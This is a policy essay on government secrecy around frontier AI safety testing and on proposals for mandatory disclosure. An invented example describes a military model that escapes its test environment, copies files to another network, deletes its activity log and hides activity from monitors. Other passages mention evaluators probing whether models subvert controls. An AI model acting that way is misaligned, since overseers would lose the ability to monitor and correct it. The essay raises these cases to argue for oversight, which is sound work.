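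The "SI" in that title stands for "super intelligence". At the end of September, Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), and CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

A planned staff move matters more than the name. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported in October that three senior officials from the center would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. If that happens, they will work for one of the people who reportedly stopped the center's reports.

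### A framework that only companies have seen

The order's 60 days ended on August 1, and the White House announced that it had finished the voluntary framework on time but did not release the text. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the framework was unclassified, although the benchmarks and thresholds were classified, and that officials would not disclose its contents or who had seen it.

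Officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House on August 4. According to Forlini (2026), the companies were there to review the current draft of the framework, and the White House had no plans to make the details public. On August 6, Fortune (2026) reported that the companies had agreed to the arrangement. The public and much of the industry still did not know which models it covered, what the thresholds were or who the trusted partners were. The framework was still unreleased on September 10, when CBS News (2026) reported on it.

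The secrecy would matter less if the framework were as optional as the order says. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that it is voluntary "in name only". Events before August partly support this. According to Transformer, the administration had used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and had delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. A company that saw this might well hesitate to refuse the government early access. But outsiders can't tell how much pressure the framework itself puts on companies unless they can read it.

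On September 9, a coalition of 28 organizations asked Trump to publish the White House AI framework, ranging from Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right to Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), the groups accepted that officials may have good reasons to withhold "some portions", but insisted that the public should see the standards, requirements and structure. They also warned that a framework known only to the largest companies puts smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage. A small developer can't easily prepare for a review without knowing what the reviewers expect.

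### The Protect Democracy lawsuit

The nonprofit Protect Democracy filed a FOIA request for the framework on August 7. It also asked for the names of the trusted partners and the legal authority for the arrangement. In its *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026), the group asked agencies to list anything they withheld and explain why, in the kind of index that courts require. It sued on September 1. The defendants are Cairncross's office, Kratsios's office, and the Commerce and Treasury departments, according to Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026).

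The first records arrived within two weeks, unusually fast for a FOIA case. The 132 pages came from Kratsios's office, but officials had redacted nearly everything. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them except that Kratsios and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

In mid-September Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four kinds of record, including the text of the framework. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government then declined to produce key documents despite an agreement the two sides had reached that month. The refusal came in a letter of October 30, with an index of 30 records totaling 60 pages, all withheld in full. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review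 Framework* (2026) describes the contents:

| Withheld records | Pages | Dates | FOIA exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | July 31 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | May 24 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies identifying trusted partners | 46 | June 25 to September 17 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The government claimed that the framework was classified (Exemption 1), protected by a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information (Exemption 3), and part of the government's internal or legal deliberations (Exemption 5). For the messages, it also claimed commercial confidentiality, because officials had chosen the trusted partners from the companies' customer lists.

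The list shows that officials were identifying partners for early access to a covered model by June 25, five weeks before the date on the framework. They had begun running at least part of the system before they finished its rules. In response to the request about legal authority, the government cited only the draft executive order. A fuller legal opinion may exist elsewhere, but these four agencies did not list one.

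The government has better reasons for withholding some records than others. A list of organizations with early access to a powerful hacking model would help anyone who wanted to steal it, and the customer lists are probably confidential. The government also normally withholds draft orders and the legal advice on them.

Withholding the framework is harder to justify. In August officials reportedly treated it as unclassified. Either that report was wrong, the final version contained something the earlier description missed, or officials classified it later. Obama's order on secrecy allows them to classify a document after someone has requested it, under stricter conditions. The claim that the framework is part of the government's internal deliberations is also weak if officials gave the same text to a group of companies. According to the letter, no part of the seven pages can be separated and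 released, but the framework's basic structure was already public in the executive order.

Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims as of November 6. Judges normally accept a plausible explanation of why a document is secret, so Protect Democracy could lose even on the framework. It asked for the testing rules, not for any model's results. Even if it won completely, the public would learn how the government decides which models are dangerous, but not which models it has found dangerous.

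### What the British institute publishes

UK AISI tests many of the same models and has published much more about them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* summarizes two years of tests of leading models in areas that matter to national security and public safety. The institute has also published hacking results for named American models. On its hardest set of tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Mythos 68.6%, according to Digital Today. GPT-5.5 also completed the 32-step network attack in two of ten attempts. No model succeeded in a separate simulated attack on industrial control systems.

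Some of these results are reassuring and others are alarming. GPT-5.5 took less than 11 minutes on one task that might take a human expert 12 hours. A hospital or bank could use that kind of information to decide how quickly to install security updates, and an attacker can't learn from it how the model did the task.

In July 2026, the month after the American halt, UK AISI published results from hacking tests of two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Transformer found that OpenAI's document on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable each listed several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. UK AISI's greater resources may explain some of the difference, since it has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff.

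Britain's practice is a limited precedent because the institute chooses whether to publish and which results to release. It may well hold back its most sensitive findings, and its tests may be less revealing than the NSA's. Still, the practice weakens the general claim that governments can't safely publish the hacking scores of named American models. If such a score is dangerous, the US government achieves little by keeping it secret after Britain has published it.

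### The case for secrecy and the case against it

The administration has not fully defended the classified process in public, but it could make a serious case for it. The best American models can now turn about half of a set of known browser flaws into attacks that take over the target. A detailed report on how a model did this could serve as instructions for criminals. A foreign intelligence service could learn from even a bare score which company's model was most worth stealing. The risk is greater because the government sees a model before its release, when software makers may not yet have fixed the flaws it can exploit.

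Publishing a test can also make it useless, because developers may train on a widely circulated benchmark, deliberately or by accident, and the model's score then stops measuring its real ability. Max Fenkell of Scale AI told FedScoop that the company kept DualChem's data out of circulation for this reason. Publishing the exact threshold for covered models would create a similar problem, because a developer could adjust a model to score just below it and avoid the government's attention. If the NSA's tests use software flaws that the government is keeping secret, publishing the questions would reveal those flaws.

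The government also depends on companies to provide unreleased products and sensitive commercial information under a framework they can legally decline to join. If they expected every bad result to become public, some might stop submitting models, and the government would know less about the most dangerous ones. Critics can't easily use both of their main arguments against this case for secrecy, because publication might drive companies away if they really are free to refuse. If they aren't, publication probably wouldn't drive them away, but the government is exercising considerable power under rules that nobody else can read.

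These are strong reasons to keep test questions, unpatched flaws and a model's methods secret, and decent reasons to keep the exact threshold secret and delay a model's results until its release. They don't justify much beyond that. CAISI published PortBench scores without the questions, and the Kimi K3 assessment reported the model's hacking ability without explaining how to carry out the attacks. Publishing who reviews a model, how long the review takes and how to appeal would not give developers anything to train the model on.

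Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Anyone could see that DeepSeek's eight-month gap depended mostly on three benchmarks. If the NSA's benchmarks have a comparable weakness, only people with access can notice it, and some of them work for the companies under review. An error could lead the government to delay a harmless model or let a dangerous one through.

The lack of public results also hurts defenders. The order is meant to give critical infrastructure operators early access to models, and it lists rural hospitals and community banks among those who should get better tools. Most such organizations will never be trusted partners. But they could still use a public warning that new models had become much better at attacking a certain type of system, even if it didn't name the models or describe any flaws.

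### Bills in Congress

Congress has considered strengthening CAISI's legal basis. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee took up in late June, would write the center's current responsibilities into law, raise its budget from about $15 million to $20 million, and require a study of whether it should leave NIST. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have drafted a broader bill, the Great American AI Act. It would authorize $100 million, have the center license independent organizations to audit AI models, and require the leading developers to have an auditor. When Transformer reported on the bill, they had not introduced it, and disagreement over how far it should override state laws had nearly ended its chances in the current Congress.

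Transformer's detailed description of both bills mentions no requirement to publish the government's test results. Legal status would protect CAISI from an administration that wanted to abolish it, and more money would let it test more models. But unless Congress also required publication, the White House could still tell CAISI not to publish its findings. Congress used its annual defense acts to require reports on civilian deaths and undisclosed software flaws, and it could require reports on AI testing in the same way.

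## Existing duties to report on AI, and their national-security exceptions

No federal law makes the US government publish what it learns from testing AI models. But California already requires the companies that build the most advanced models to publish some of their own safety findings, and New York will do the same from January 2027. Legislators wrote these laws with commercial products in mind. A company that moved a model into secret government work would probably keep reporting on its other models but stop reporting on that one.

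### What California makes companies publish

California's *SB 53* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, covers developers who have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties apply only to "large" developers, whose revenue was above $500 million in the previous year.

The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, acting without meaningful human oversight to commit a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft, or evading the control of its developer or user.

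A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework explains how the company decides that a model is dangerous, how it responds, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. If the company materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The company must also publish a report on each new model, or substantially modified version, by the day it is deployed. The report must summarize the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. Anyone can see when a company releases a model and whether a report came with it. But the summary can be short, and a company that uses a powerful model only internally never has to publish a report on it.

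### What California receives in confidence

A large developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. It must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the same office within 15 days of discovering them, and these reports are confidential too. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The California Legislature justified the secrecy by saying that publishing such reports could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

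Starting January 1, 2027, the office must produce a yearly report with anonymized, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The report goes to the Legislature and the governor, which should in practice make it public. It will not cover the summaries on internal use, so the public may never learn anything from them.

The number of incidents could also be very low. The theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) or a loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, as does a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk. As with the yearly surveillance statistics, a low total might reflect the definition more than what happened. Because only a few companies train models this large, the office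 may also have to leave out most of the detail to keep them anonymous.

### Redactions, penalties and the threat from Washington

A company can redact its published documents to protect its trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". It must also keep the unredacted version for five years.

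The national-security ground for redaction is broad. The company doesn't have to show that the information is classified, and no official has to agree that publishing it would do harm. Nobody reviews the redactions in advance. The state attorney general can sue a company for failing to publish a compliant document, and could presumably demand the full version in the lawsuit.

SB 53 has a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, whereas the federal duty to declassify surveillance opinions has none. Each penalty is at most 0.2% of yearly revenue for even the smallest company the main duties cover, so it probably matters less than the embarrassment of a lawsuit, which only the attorney general can bring.

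SB 53 gives way to federal law, and President Trump has tried to limit state regulation of AI by executive order. In April 2026, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) that the California and New York laws could conflict with that effort. But an executive order can't repeal a state statute. Congress or a court would have to override it, and the draft Great American AI Act was unlikely to pass in the current Congress. SB 53 therefore remained law in late 2026.

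### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state and requires large developers to publish safety protocols, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Wiley. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the act and can approve federal rules as an alternative standard for reporting incidents, according to Davis Polk, another law firm. Governor Hochul made her approval conditional on amendments that brought the act closer to California's law, so a secret federal project could probably avoid it in similar ways. The department could use its broad rulemaking power to narrow or clarify the exceptions.

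The EU's AI Act requires companies that put general-purpose AI models on the European market to publish a summary of the data they used for training. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess risks and report serious incidents, but they report to regulators, under confidentiality rules. Developers that sign a voluntary code of practice also agree to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and test results where these are needed to manage the risks. Article 2(3) of the act excludes AI systems used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever builds or runs them. A system that also has civilian uses is still covered for those uses. The exclusion mentions AI systems but not the general-purpose models they are built on, so a company that sold one model both to an army and to European businesses would keep its duties for that model.

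### The government's own AI systems

State and European laws apply to companies. Presidential memoranda set the reporting rules for the AI that US military and intelligence agencies use, and the next president can replace those memoranda.

In October 2024 President Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) and a framework for managing the risks of AI in national security. The framework banned some uses and labeled others "high-impact", such as classifying a person as a suspected terrorist. Agencies had to send the president's national security adviser a yearly inventory of their high-impact uses. Officials responsible for privacy and civil liberties had to report on how their agencies used AI. Each agency decided how much of this information it could safely release to the public.

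NSM-25 also called for the AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI in 2025, to report each year on what safety tests of frontier models had found and whether any problems needed fixing. The report was for the president and other agencies, and the memorandum did not require a public version.

On June 5, 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) called the old memorandum outdated and said it had burdened agencies with "ideological mandates". The public lost less information than the rescission might suggest, because the most informative of the old reports had gone to the White House.

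The replacement gave officials 90 days, until September 3, to issue a policy on governing AI in national security systems, including "reporting requirements". It doesn't specify what agencies must report, to whom, or whether any of it should be public. The policy is supposed to be as consistent as possible with the rules for ordinary federal AI systems, which require agencies to post a yearly inventory of their AI uses. Officials could publish a similar list for at least some national security systems, but they need to match the ordinary rules only "to the extent appropriate".

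The memorandum gave officials until October 3 to submit standard methods for testing national security AI, which the White House would review "prior to publication, where appropriate". So the public may eventually see how agencies test their systems, but the memorandum contains no similar provision for publishing the results.

It also defines "AI incident response", which covers malfunctions, attacks and data leaks, but never uses the term again. The term may appear in the classified annex that was due at the same time as the policy, or it may be left over from an earlier draft. Either way, the published text doesn't require anyone to report an AI incident to the public.

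Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reads this memorandum and the executive order on testing as signs of a more careful approach than the administration took before. The memorandum does require AI systems to be reliable and controllable, and it makes commanders and agency heads responsible for their lawful use. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) calls the memorandum's civil liberties promises "lip service". Outsiders have little evidence to judge who is right, because agencies don't have to report publicly on whether they keep these promises.

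### What companies let outside evaluators publish

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies and publish their conclusions. These evaluators can compare what a company publishes with its internal evidence, whereas SB 53 requires only the company's own summary. The arrangements are voluntary, although both companies had signed a White House accord that included a pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

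Publication was the hardest part to negotiate. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised "editorial independence". In October, however, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, citing two unnamed people. The companies were worried about trade secrets. Another source told Reuters that the information companies most want to protect can be what shows how risky a model is.

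On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto the conclusions that METR's six evaluators publish, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the company can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

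METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, dated November 5, 2026, examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to keep confidential information from helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

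METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from the models it had in mid-July was low, but says those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Anthropic's power to redact did not keep this disagreement secret, which is an advantage over a report the company writes itself. Readers still can't check who is right if the evidence is confidential.

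OpenAI announced its arrangements on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Apollo Research's terms with OpenAI are the most detailed. Six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the conditions for the two reports Apollo will publish. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and name questions it could not assess.

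Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI's employees unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This keeps an employee's careless remark from being treated as a finding. It also lets the company keep an accurate but awkward remark out of a report by refusing to confirm it, though Apollo can disclose the refusal.

The other projects are narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on OpenAI's internal alignment tests, which measure behavior such as deception. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Goodfire will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but also plans to publish findings. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought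 the program fell far short of the "employee level" access that Sam Altman had promised. Mowshowitz agreed that the program did not meet the promise, but welcomed it because nobody had forced OpenAI to do anything.

The redactions in a surveillance court opinion show only that something is missing, while the best of these terms let METR disclose whether its findings depended significantly on what the company removed. But the right to publish comes from an agreement with the company, and would be much less useful if the government controlled the information.

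### What would still appear if a model became classified

Suppose a large California developer is training the successor to its main commercial model when the Pentagon takes over the project under a classified contract. The company's staff continue the training in secure facilities, and the contract forbids them to disclose anything about the model, including its existence. The company keeps selling its older models.

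| Report | Would it still appear? | What would be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework (SB 53) | Yes | Anything specific to the secret model |
| Report on the new model (SB 53) | Probably not | Its risk assessments and test results |
| Incidents and internal-use summaries sent to California | For the company's other models | Incidents and risks in the secret project |
| California's yearly report | Yes | Any incident the state never heard about |
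| EU training-data summary | Not if the model stays off the European market | The whole summary |
| Federal reports on AI in national security | Perhaps, but only inside the government | Any guaranteed public version |
| Outside evaluators' reports | For unclassified work | The secret model, and perhaps the fact that evaluators had no access to it |

The most important gap comes from a sentence near the end of SB 53, which says the law does not apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal entity and a developer. The word "strictly" should mean that a company still has to report if the contract only makes publication inconvenient or doesn't mention the subject. But the company and the Pentagon write the contract, so they can include terms that create a conflict.

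Even without that sentence, a company might avoid having to publish the report on the new model. The report is due when the company "deploys" a model, and giving a model to someone primarily to develop or evaluate it doesn't count. The Pentagon could therefore receive and test the model for a long time before the company owed a report. Once agencies began using the model for operations, the company would in principle have to publish the report but could redact it on national-security grounds.

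Even a heavily redacted report would show the public that a new model existed and that the company was withholding something. If the contract overrode the law instead, the company wouldn't publish a report, and the public wouldn't know that one was missing.

Another gap in SB 53 is that its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". If soldiers used the model lawfully and it contributed to a disaster, the law might not count that as a catastrophic risk. The exclusion applies less clearly if the model escaped the company's control during training or a foreign government stole it, because those risks come from how the company develops and stores the model. On a natural reading, the company would still have to report the most serious of these incidents to California unless the contract prevented it.

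In practice, a contract for classified work would very likely bar reports to state emergency officials. They ordinarily have no right to classified information, and an employee who sent it to them could be committing a federal crime. SB 53 protects employees who warn the state attorney general or a federal authority about a catastrophic danger, but a state can't authorize anyone to reveal federal secrets. An employee on the project would be much safer going to a federal official with the right clearance, but that official would have no general duty to tell the public.

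Incident reports could also bypass California because its Office of Emergency Services may accept a federal reporting rule in place of its own if the federal standards are at least roughly as strict. The federal rule doesn't have to require that California receive any reports. The aim of sparing companies from reporting twice is sensible, but a company that chose the federal route could stop reporting incidents to the state even for its unclassified models. Unless federal officials shared the reports, California's yearly total would fall without any improvement in safety.

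The gaps would be smaller if the secret model were a modified version of one sold to the public. The company would still have to publish the results for the commercial version, and readers could reasonably guess what the secret one could do. They wouldn't know how the model had changed after the Pentagon asked for training on classified data, or for a version that never refused a request. A substantially modified version would normally need its own report, subject to the same exceptions. If government staff made the changes themselves, California almost certainly couldn't require a federal agency to publish anything.

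Outside evaluators wouldn't fill the gap. The company could admit them to the project only if the government agreed and they had clearances, and the government would then decide what they could publish. Apollo's right to name the questions it could not assess is useful when a company refuses access, but not when evaluators don't know the model exists or when cleared evaluators aren't allowed to mention it.

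Some records from before the contract might survive outside the project. If the company's staff had already been using an early version of the model, the company might have assessed the risks and sent California a confidential summary. That summary could be the only evidence of the model's dangers that anyone outside the company and the federal government had received, and the state's yearly public report would not include it.

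## What a duty to publish classified AI safety findings would have to contain

California can't make a company report on a model inside a classified federal contract, but Congress could order the agencies that build or test AI in secret to publish some of their safety findings. These are test results, incidents and risk assessments that bear on whether a system could cause serious harm. The older disclosure duties show which legal wording holds up and which lets officials delay. They help less with the danger that any reader could misuse a published finding, which is greater for AI than for court opinions or air strikes. Congress would therefore have to sort the findings first.

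### Which findings are safe to publish

The table runs from the safest kind of finding to the most dangerous, with invented examples:

| Finding | Invented example | Risk of publishing it |
|---|---|---|
| A test took place | Testers measured a model's hacking ability in the spring | Very small, unless the project itself is secret |
| The result | The model crossed the danger threshold | Rivals learn roughly what the model can do |
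| The type of failure | The model got out of its test environment | Attackers learn what to try on similar models |
| The method | The steps the model took to get out | Others can repeat it |
| A working exploit or recipe | The attack code itself | Anyone can use it |

Officials could nearly always disclose that a test took place, and could usually disclose the result. British and American testers have published leading models' scores on hacking tests without showing how to carry out an attack. Attack code and instructions for making a pathogen should stay secret, and nobody needs them to judge whether officials handled a danger sensibly.

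It is harder to decide whether the law should require publishing the type of failure and the method, because the risk depends on who can use the model. Suppose a public chatbot gives weapons advice whenever a user splits the question into small parts. Describing that failure comes close to publishing the method. The same description of a model in a locked military data center would not help a criminal unless a commercial model has the same weakness. That is quite likely if both are versions of one model, so officials should be able to delay publication until the developer has fixed the public version.

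Even a bare result can be sensitive. If a model completes a step toward a biological weapon that experts thought no AI could manage, people who learn of it will know that the step is possible. This is a decent reason to delay publishing such a result or to describe it vaguely. The reason is weaker for hacking, because the public already knows that several models can attack a simulated company network.

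William Colby, a former head of the CIA, proposed that intelligence agencies publish "politically significant information needed for public decision-making" and keep the technical detail secret. In *AI and Declassification*, Klein (2024), a former chair of the government's privacy oversight board, doubts that this would work, because insiders would be tempted to call every borderline case technical. The temptation would be greater with AI, since almost every safety finding is technical in some sense. A statute that listed the items to be published would leave insiders less room to do this than a general principle like Colby's.

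### What would trigger the duty

The 2015 surveillance law lets the executive branch decide which court opinions are "significant". An AI law could instead name the events that trigger publication. Three would cover most of what the public needs to know about: a test result that crosses a danger threshold, a serious incident, and a decision to use a system despite the testers' warning.

Officials could still weaken the duty by changing its definitions. The NSA director sets the current threshold for dangerous hacking ability in secret, and could raise it after an awkward result. Rocco's *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret* quotes Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, who compares AI oversight with banking, where outside auditors have to know what counts as a violation. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill from Rep. Moran's office,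 would have a cabinet secretary set capability thresholds by regulation, which agencies normally have to publish. Exact thresholds for hacking tests might have to stay secret so that developers can't aim just below them. But officials could announce when they change one, and report results under both the old and new thresholds for a year.

A military command can keep an air strike out of the Pentagon's reports on civilian deaths by leaving its assessment of the strike open. An AI law should therefore require officials to count an incident from the day someone reports a reasonable suspicion that it happened, and let them correct the entry later.

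The duty should probably apply to a whole project rather than to each model. Americans for Responsible Innovation recommended a similar approach for commercial AI in a May 2026 letter to the White House. The group wanted the government to select developers for review, because a system's abilities depend on the model, its computing power and its "scaffolding", the software around the model that lets it use tools and work through long tasks. A model that tests below the threshold in January may cross it in June with better scaffolding, without being retrained.

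### What officials would publish, and who would approve it

A report split into public and classified parts would suit AI findings better than redacted copies of the test reports. For each event, the public part would briefly state the kind of danger, the result, what officials did about it and, where safe to disclose, the type of failure. It would also give yearly totals, including the number of tests that found nothing alarming. Outsiders could check the Pentagon's reports because those reports described individual strikes. Totals are needed too, since the number of software flaws disclosed meant little without the number reviewed.

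The people who ran the test should write the public entry. Under the surveillance law, the Attorney General, whose department usually argued the case, instead summarizes a withheld opinion. A Canadian technique called square-bracket redaction replaces the black box with a few bracketed words describing what is missing, such as "[*a specific document*]". Klein likewise wants the court or oversight body that wrote the original to choose those words, while the agency reviewing the document only checks that they reveal no secrets.

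Someone still has to settle disagreements about what stays secret, and the officials in charge of testing are badly placed to do it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard for dangerous models and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch an error. The government's civilian testers are not clearly independent either. *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story on PBS News, describes a recent request that officials at the Commerce Department's testing center report informally to a White House office.

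The best precedent is the board of private citizens that ruled on releasing the Kennedy assassination files. A similar panel for AI would need security clearances and the power to order publication. The president could overrule it, but only personally and with a public explanation. Congress would also have to plan for vacancies, because the nuclear safety board lost its quorum when the White House left seats empty. Panel members could stay until their successors arrive, and an inspector general could take over if too few remained.

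This clause would be the hardest to pass. The Kennedy board's weaker claim on 30-year-old records nearly caused a constitutional fight. Finding members might also be difficult, because many people who understand frontier models well have worked for the companies that build them.

### A deadline and a limit on redactions

The nuclear safety law has the best deadline among the older duties because its 45 days run from a published date, while the 180 days for surveillance opinions run from a date that officials can keep secret. For AI, the period could start when testers log the event, with one extension if a software maker needs time to fix a flaw.

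Prompt publication matters more for AI safety findings than for court opinions. *Under the Radar*, a paper from the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, estimates that in early 2026 the models companies used only internally were about two months ahead of the public ones. If that gap is typical, public models could overtake a secret one well before a 180-day review ended, and the warning would come too late to help anyone prepare.

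The law would also need to require officials to disclose, in every case, at least that an event occurred, what kind of danger it involved and what they did about it. The Kennedy law instead required "clear and convincing evidence" of harm before a record could be withheld. That worked because few of the records were still sensitive, but many records from a current project would be.

A duty to release documents can produce very little unless it sets a minimum for what must be disclosed. Marcus found almost nothing readable in the first records that the White House released about its AI framework. The government later withheld the framework itself and, according to Bot Mutiny, claimed that disclosure could cause "grave damage" to national security. A reader can't tell from such a general claim which passage is dangerous or why.

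### What would happen if officials ignored it

The surveillance law has no penalty and gives nobody a right to sue, so the March 2026 opinion could stay secret past any plausible deadline. Requests under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) wouldn't solve this. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports a record backlog of requests in fiscal 2025, and says the Education Department took an average of 171 days to complete even a simple one.

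Congress could give outsiders a narrow right to sue over whether officials published a complete entry on time. Judges usually defer to agencies about what is secret, but here they would only need to check the date and the required items, and could order officials to publish what was missing. In the 2019 case over old surveillance opinions, the judge held that a FOIA court could not order the Attorney General to write a summary, so the new law would have to give courts that power explicitly.

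Because a lawsuit would still be slow, Congress could also forbid the project to use a system in operations while an entry about it is overdue. Surveillance judges have had similar leverage over agencies, which can't run the surveillance program without their approval. The ban would have to actually stop the system's use, unlike the lapse of Section 702, which left the surveillance running. A president would probably insist on an emergency waiver, which should be public and expire after a few weeks.

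Penalties designed for companies would not apply to the government. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) describes a Senate measure that would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure by certain AI companies. The commission polices businesses, so it could do little about the NSA. Voluntary promises are even weaker. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that six companies are due to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. But Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, calls the underlying accord "nonbinding", so a company that missed the date would break no law.

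### An invented year in a secret project

In an invented example, a classified military project runs 40 evaluations of its model in a year. The model crosses a danger threshold in six of them: four for hacking, one for help with biological weapons, and one for hiding activity from human monitors. There are also two incidents. In March the model gets out of a test environment and copies files to another government network, and in August it deletes part of its own activity log. In October officials begin using the model although the testers advised against it.

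| Form of duty | What the public would see | How officials could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Document release | Nine documents, largely blacked out | Deliver the worst findings in a spoken briefing |
| Yearly counts | 40 evaluations, six crossings, two incidents | Run many easy tests, or narrow the definitions |
| Split report | A readable account of some or all of the nine events | Move an event into the classified part |

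Releasing the documents would give readers the testers' own words, and perhaps a revealing sentence that the reviewers missed. But officials decide what gets written down. They could also put all six results into one long report, so that a dispute over a single redaction would delay all of them.

The counts would be quick to read and easy to manipulate. If the model crossed a threshold in six of 40 evaluations, the rate would be 15%. The project could cut that to 5%, without improving safety, by adding 80 tests in which the model was certain to stay below the threshold. If one version of the model produced all six results, officials could count versions and report one crossing. They could also define an incident as an event that injures someone, which is roughly how California's law treats a loss of control, and report none.

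In a split report, officials could leave out the August incident, and no black bar would show that anything was missing. They could also group the events, as the DNI's office did with the sick researchers in Wuhan, and write that "several" evaluations had identified concerns.

Congress could make cheating harder by requiring the counts and the entries together. Six crossings, two incidents and one decision to go ahead should produce nine entries, so a reader who found only seven would know that two were missing. An inspector general would have to compare both with the testers' log, because officials could otherwise leave an event out of both. One entry might read:

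> Between October and December, officials approved limited use of a model that had hidden some of its activity from human monitors during a test. The testers had advised waiting until they could repeat the test with [*a different monitoring method*]. A person must approve each action the model takes on a live network.

A foreign government would learn from this disclosure that the military lets an AI model act on live networks, which it may well have assumed already. Americans would find out that officials had overruled their own testers, and a member of Congress could ask in public why the officials didn't wait.

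### The mosaic argument and language models

Language models considerably strengthen the government's "mosaic" argument, that harmless-looking fragments can add up to a secret. As Klein explains, a language model predicts missing text from its context, and redacting a document leaves the context around the missing text in place. The size of each black box also shows roughly how long the hidden passage is.

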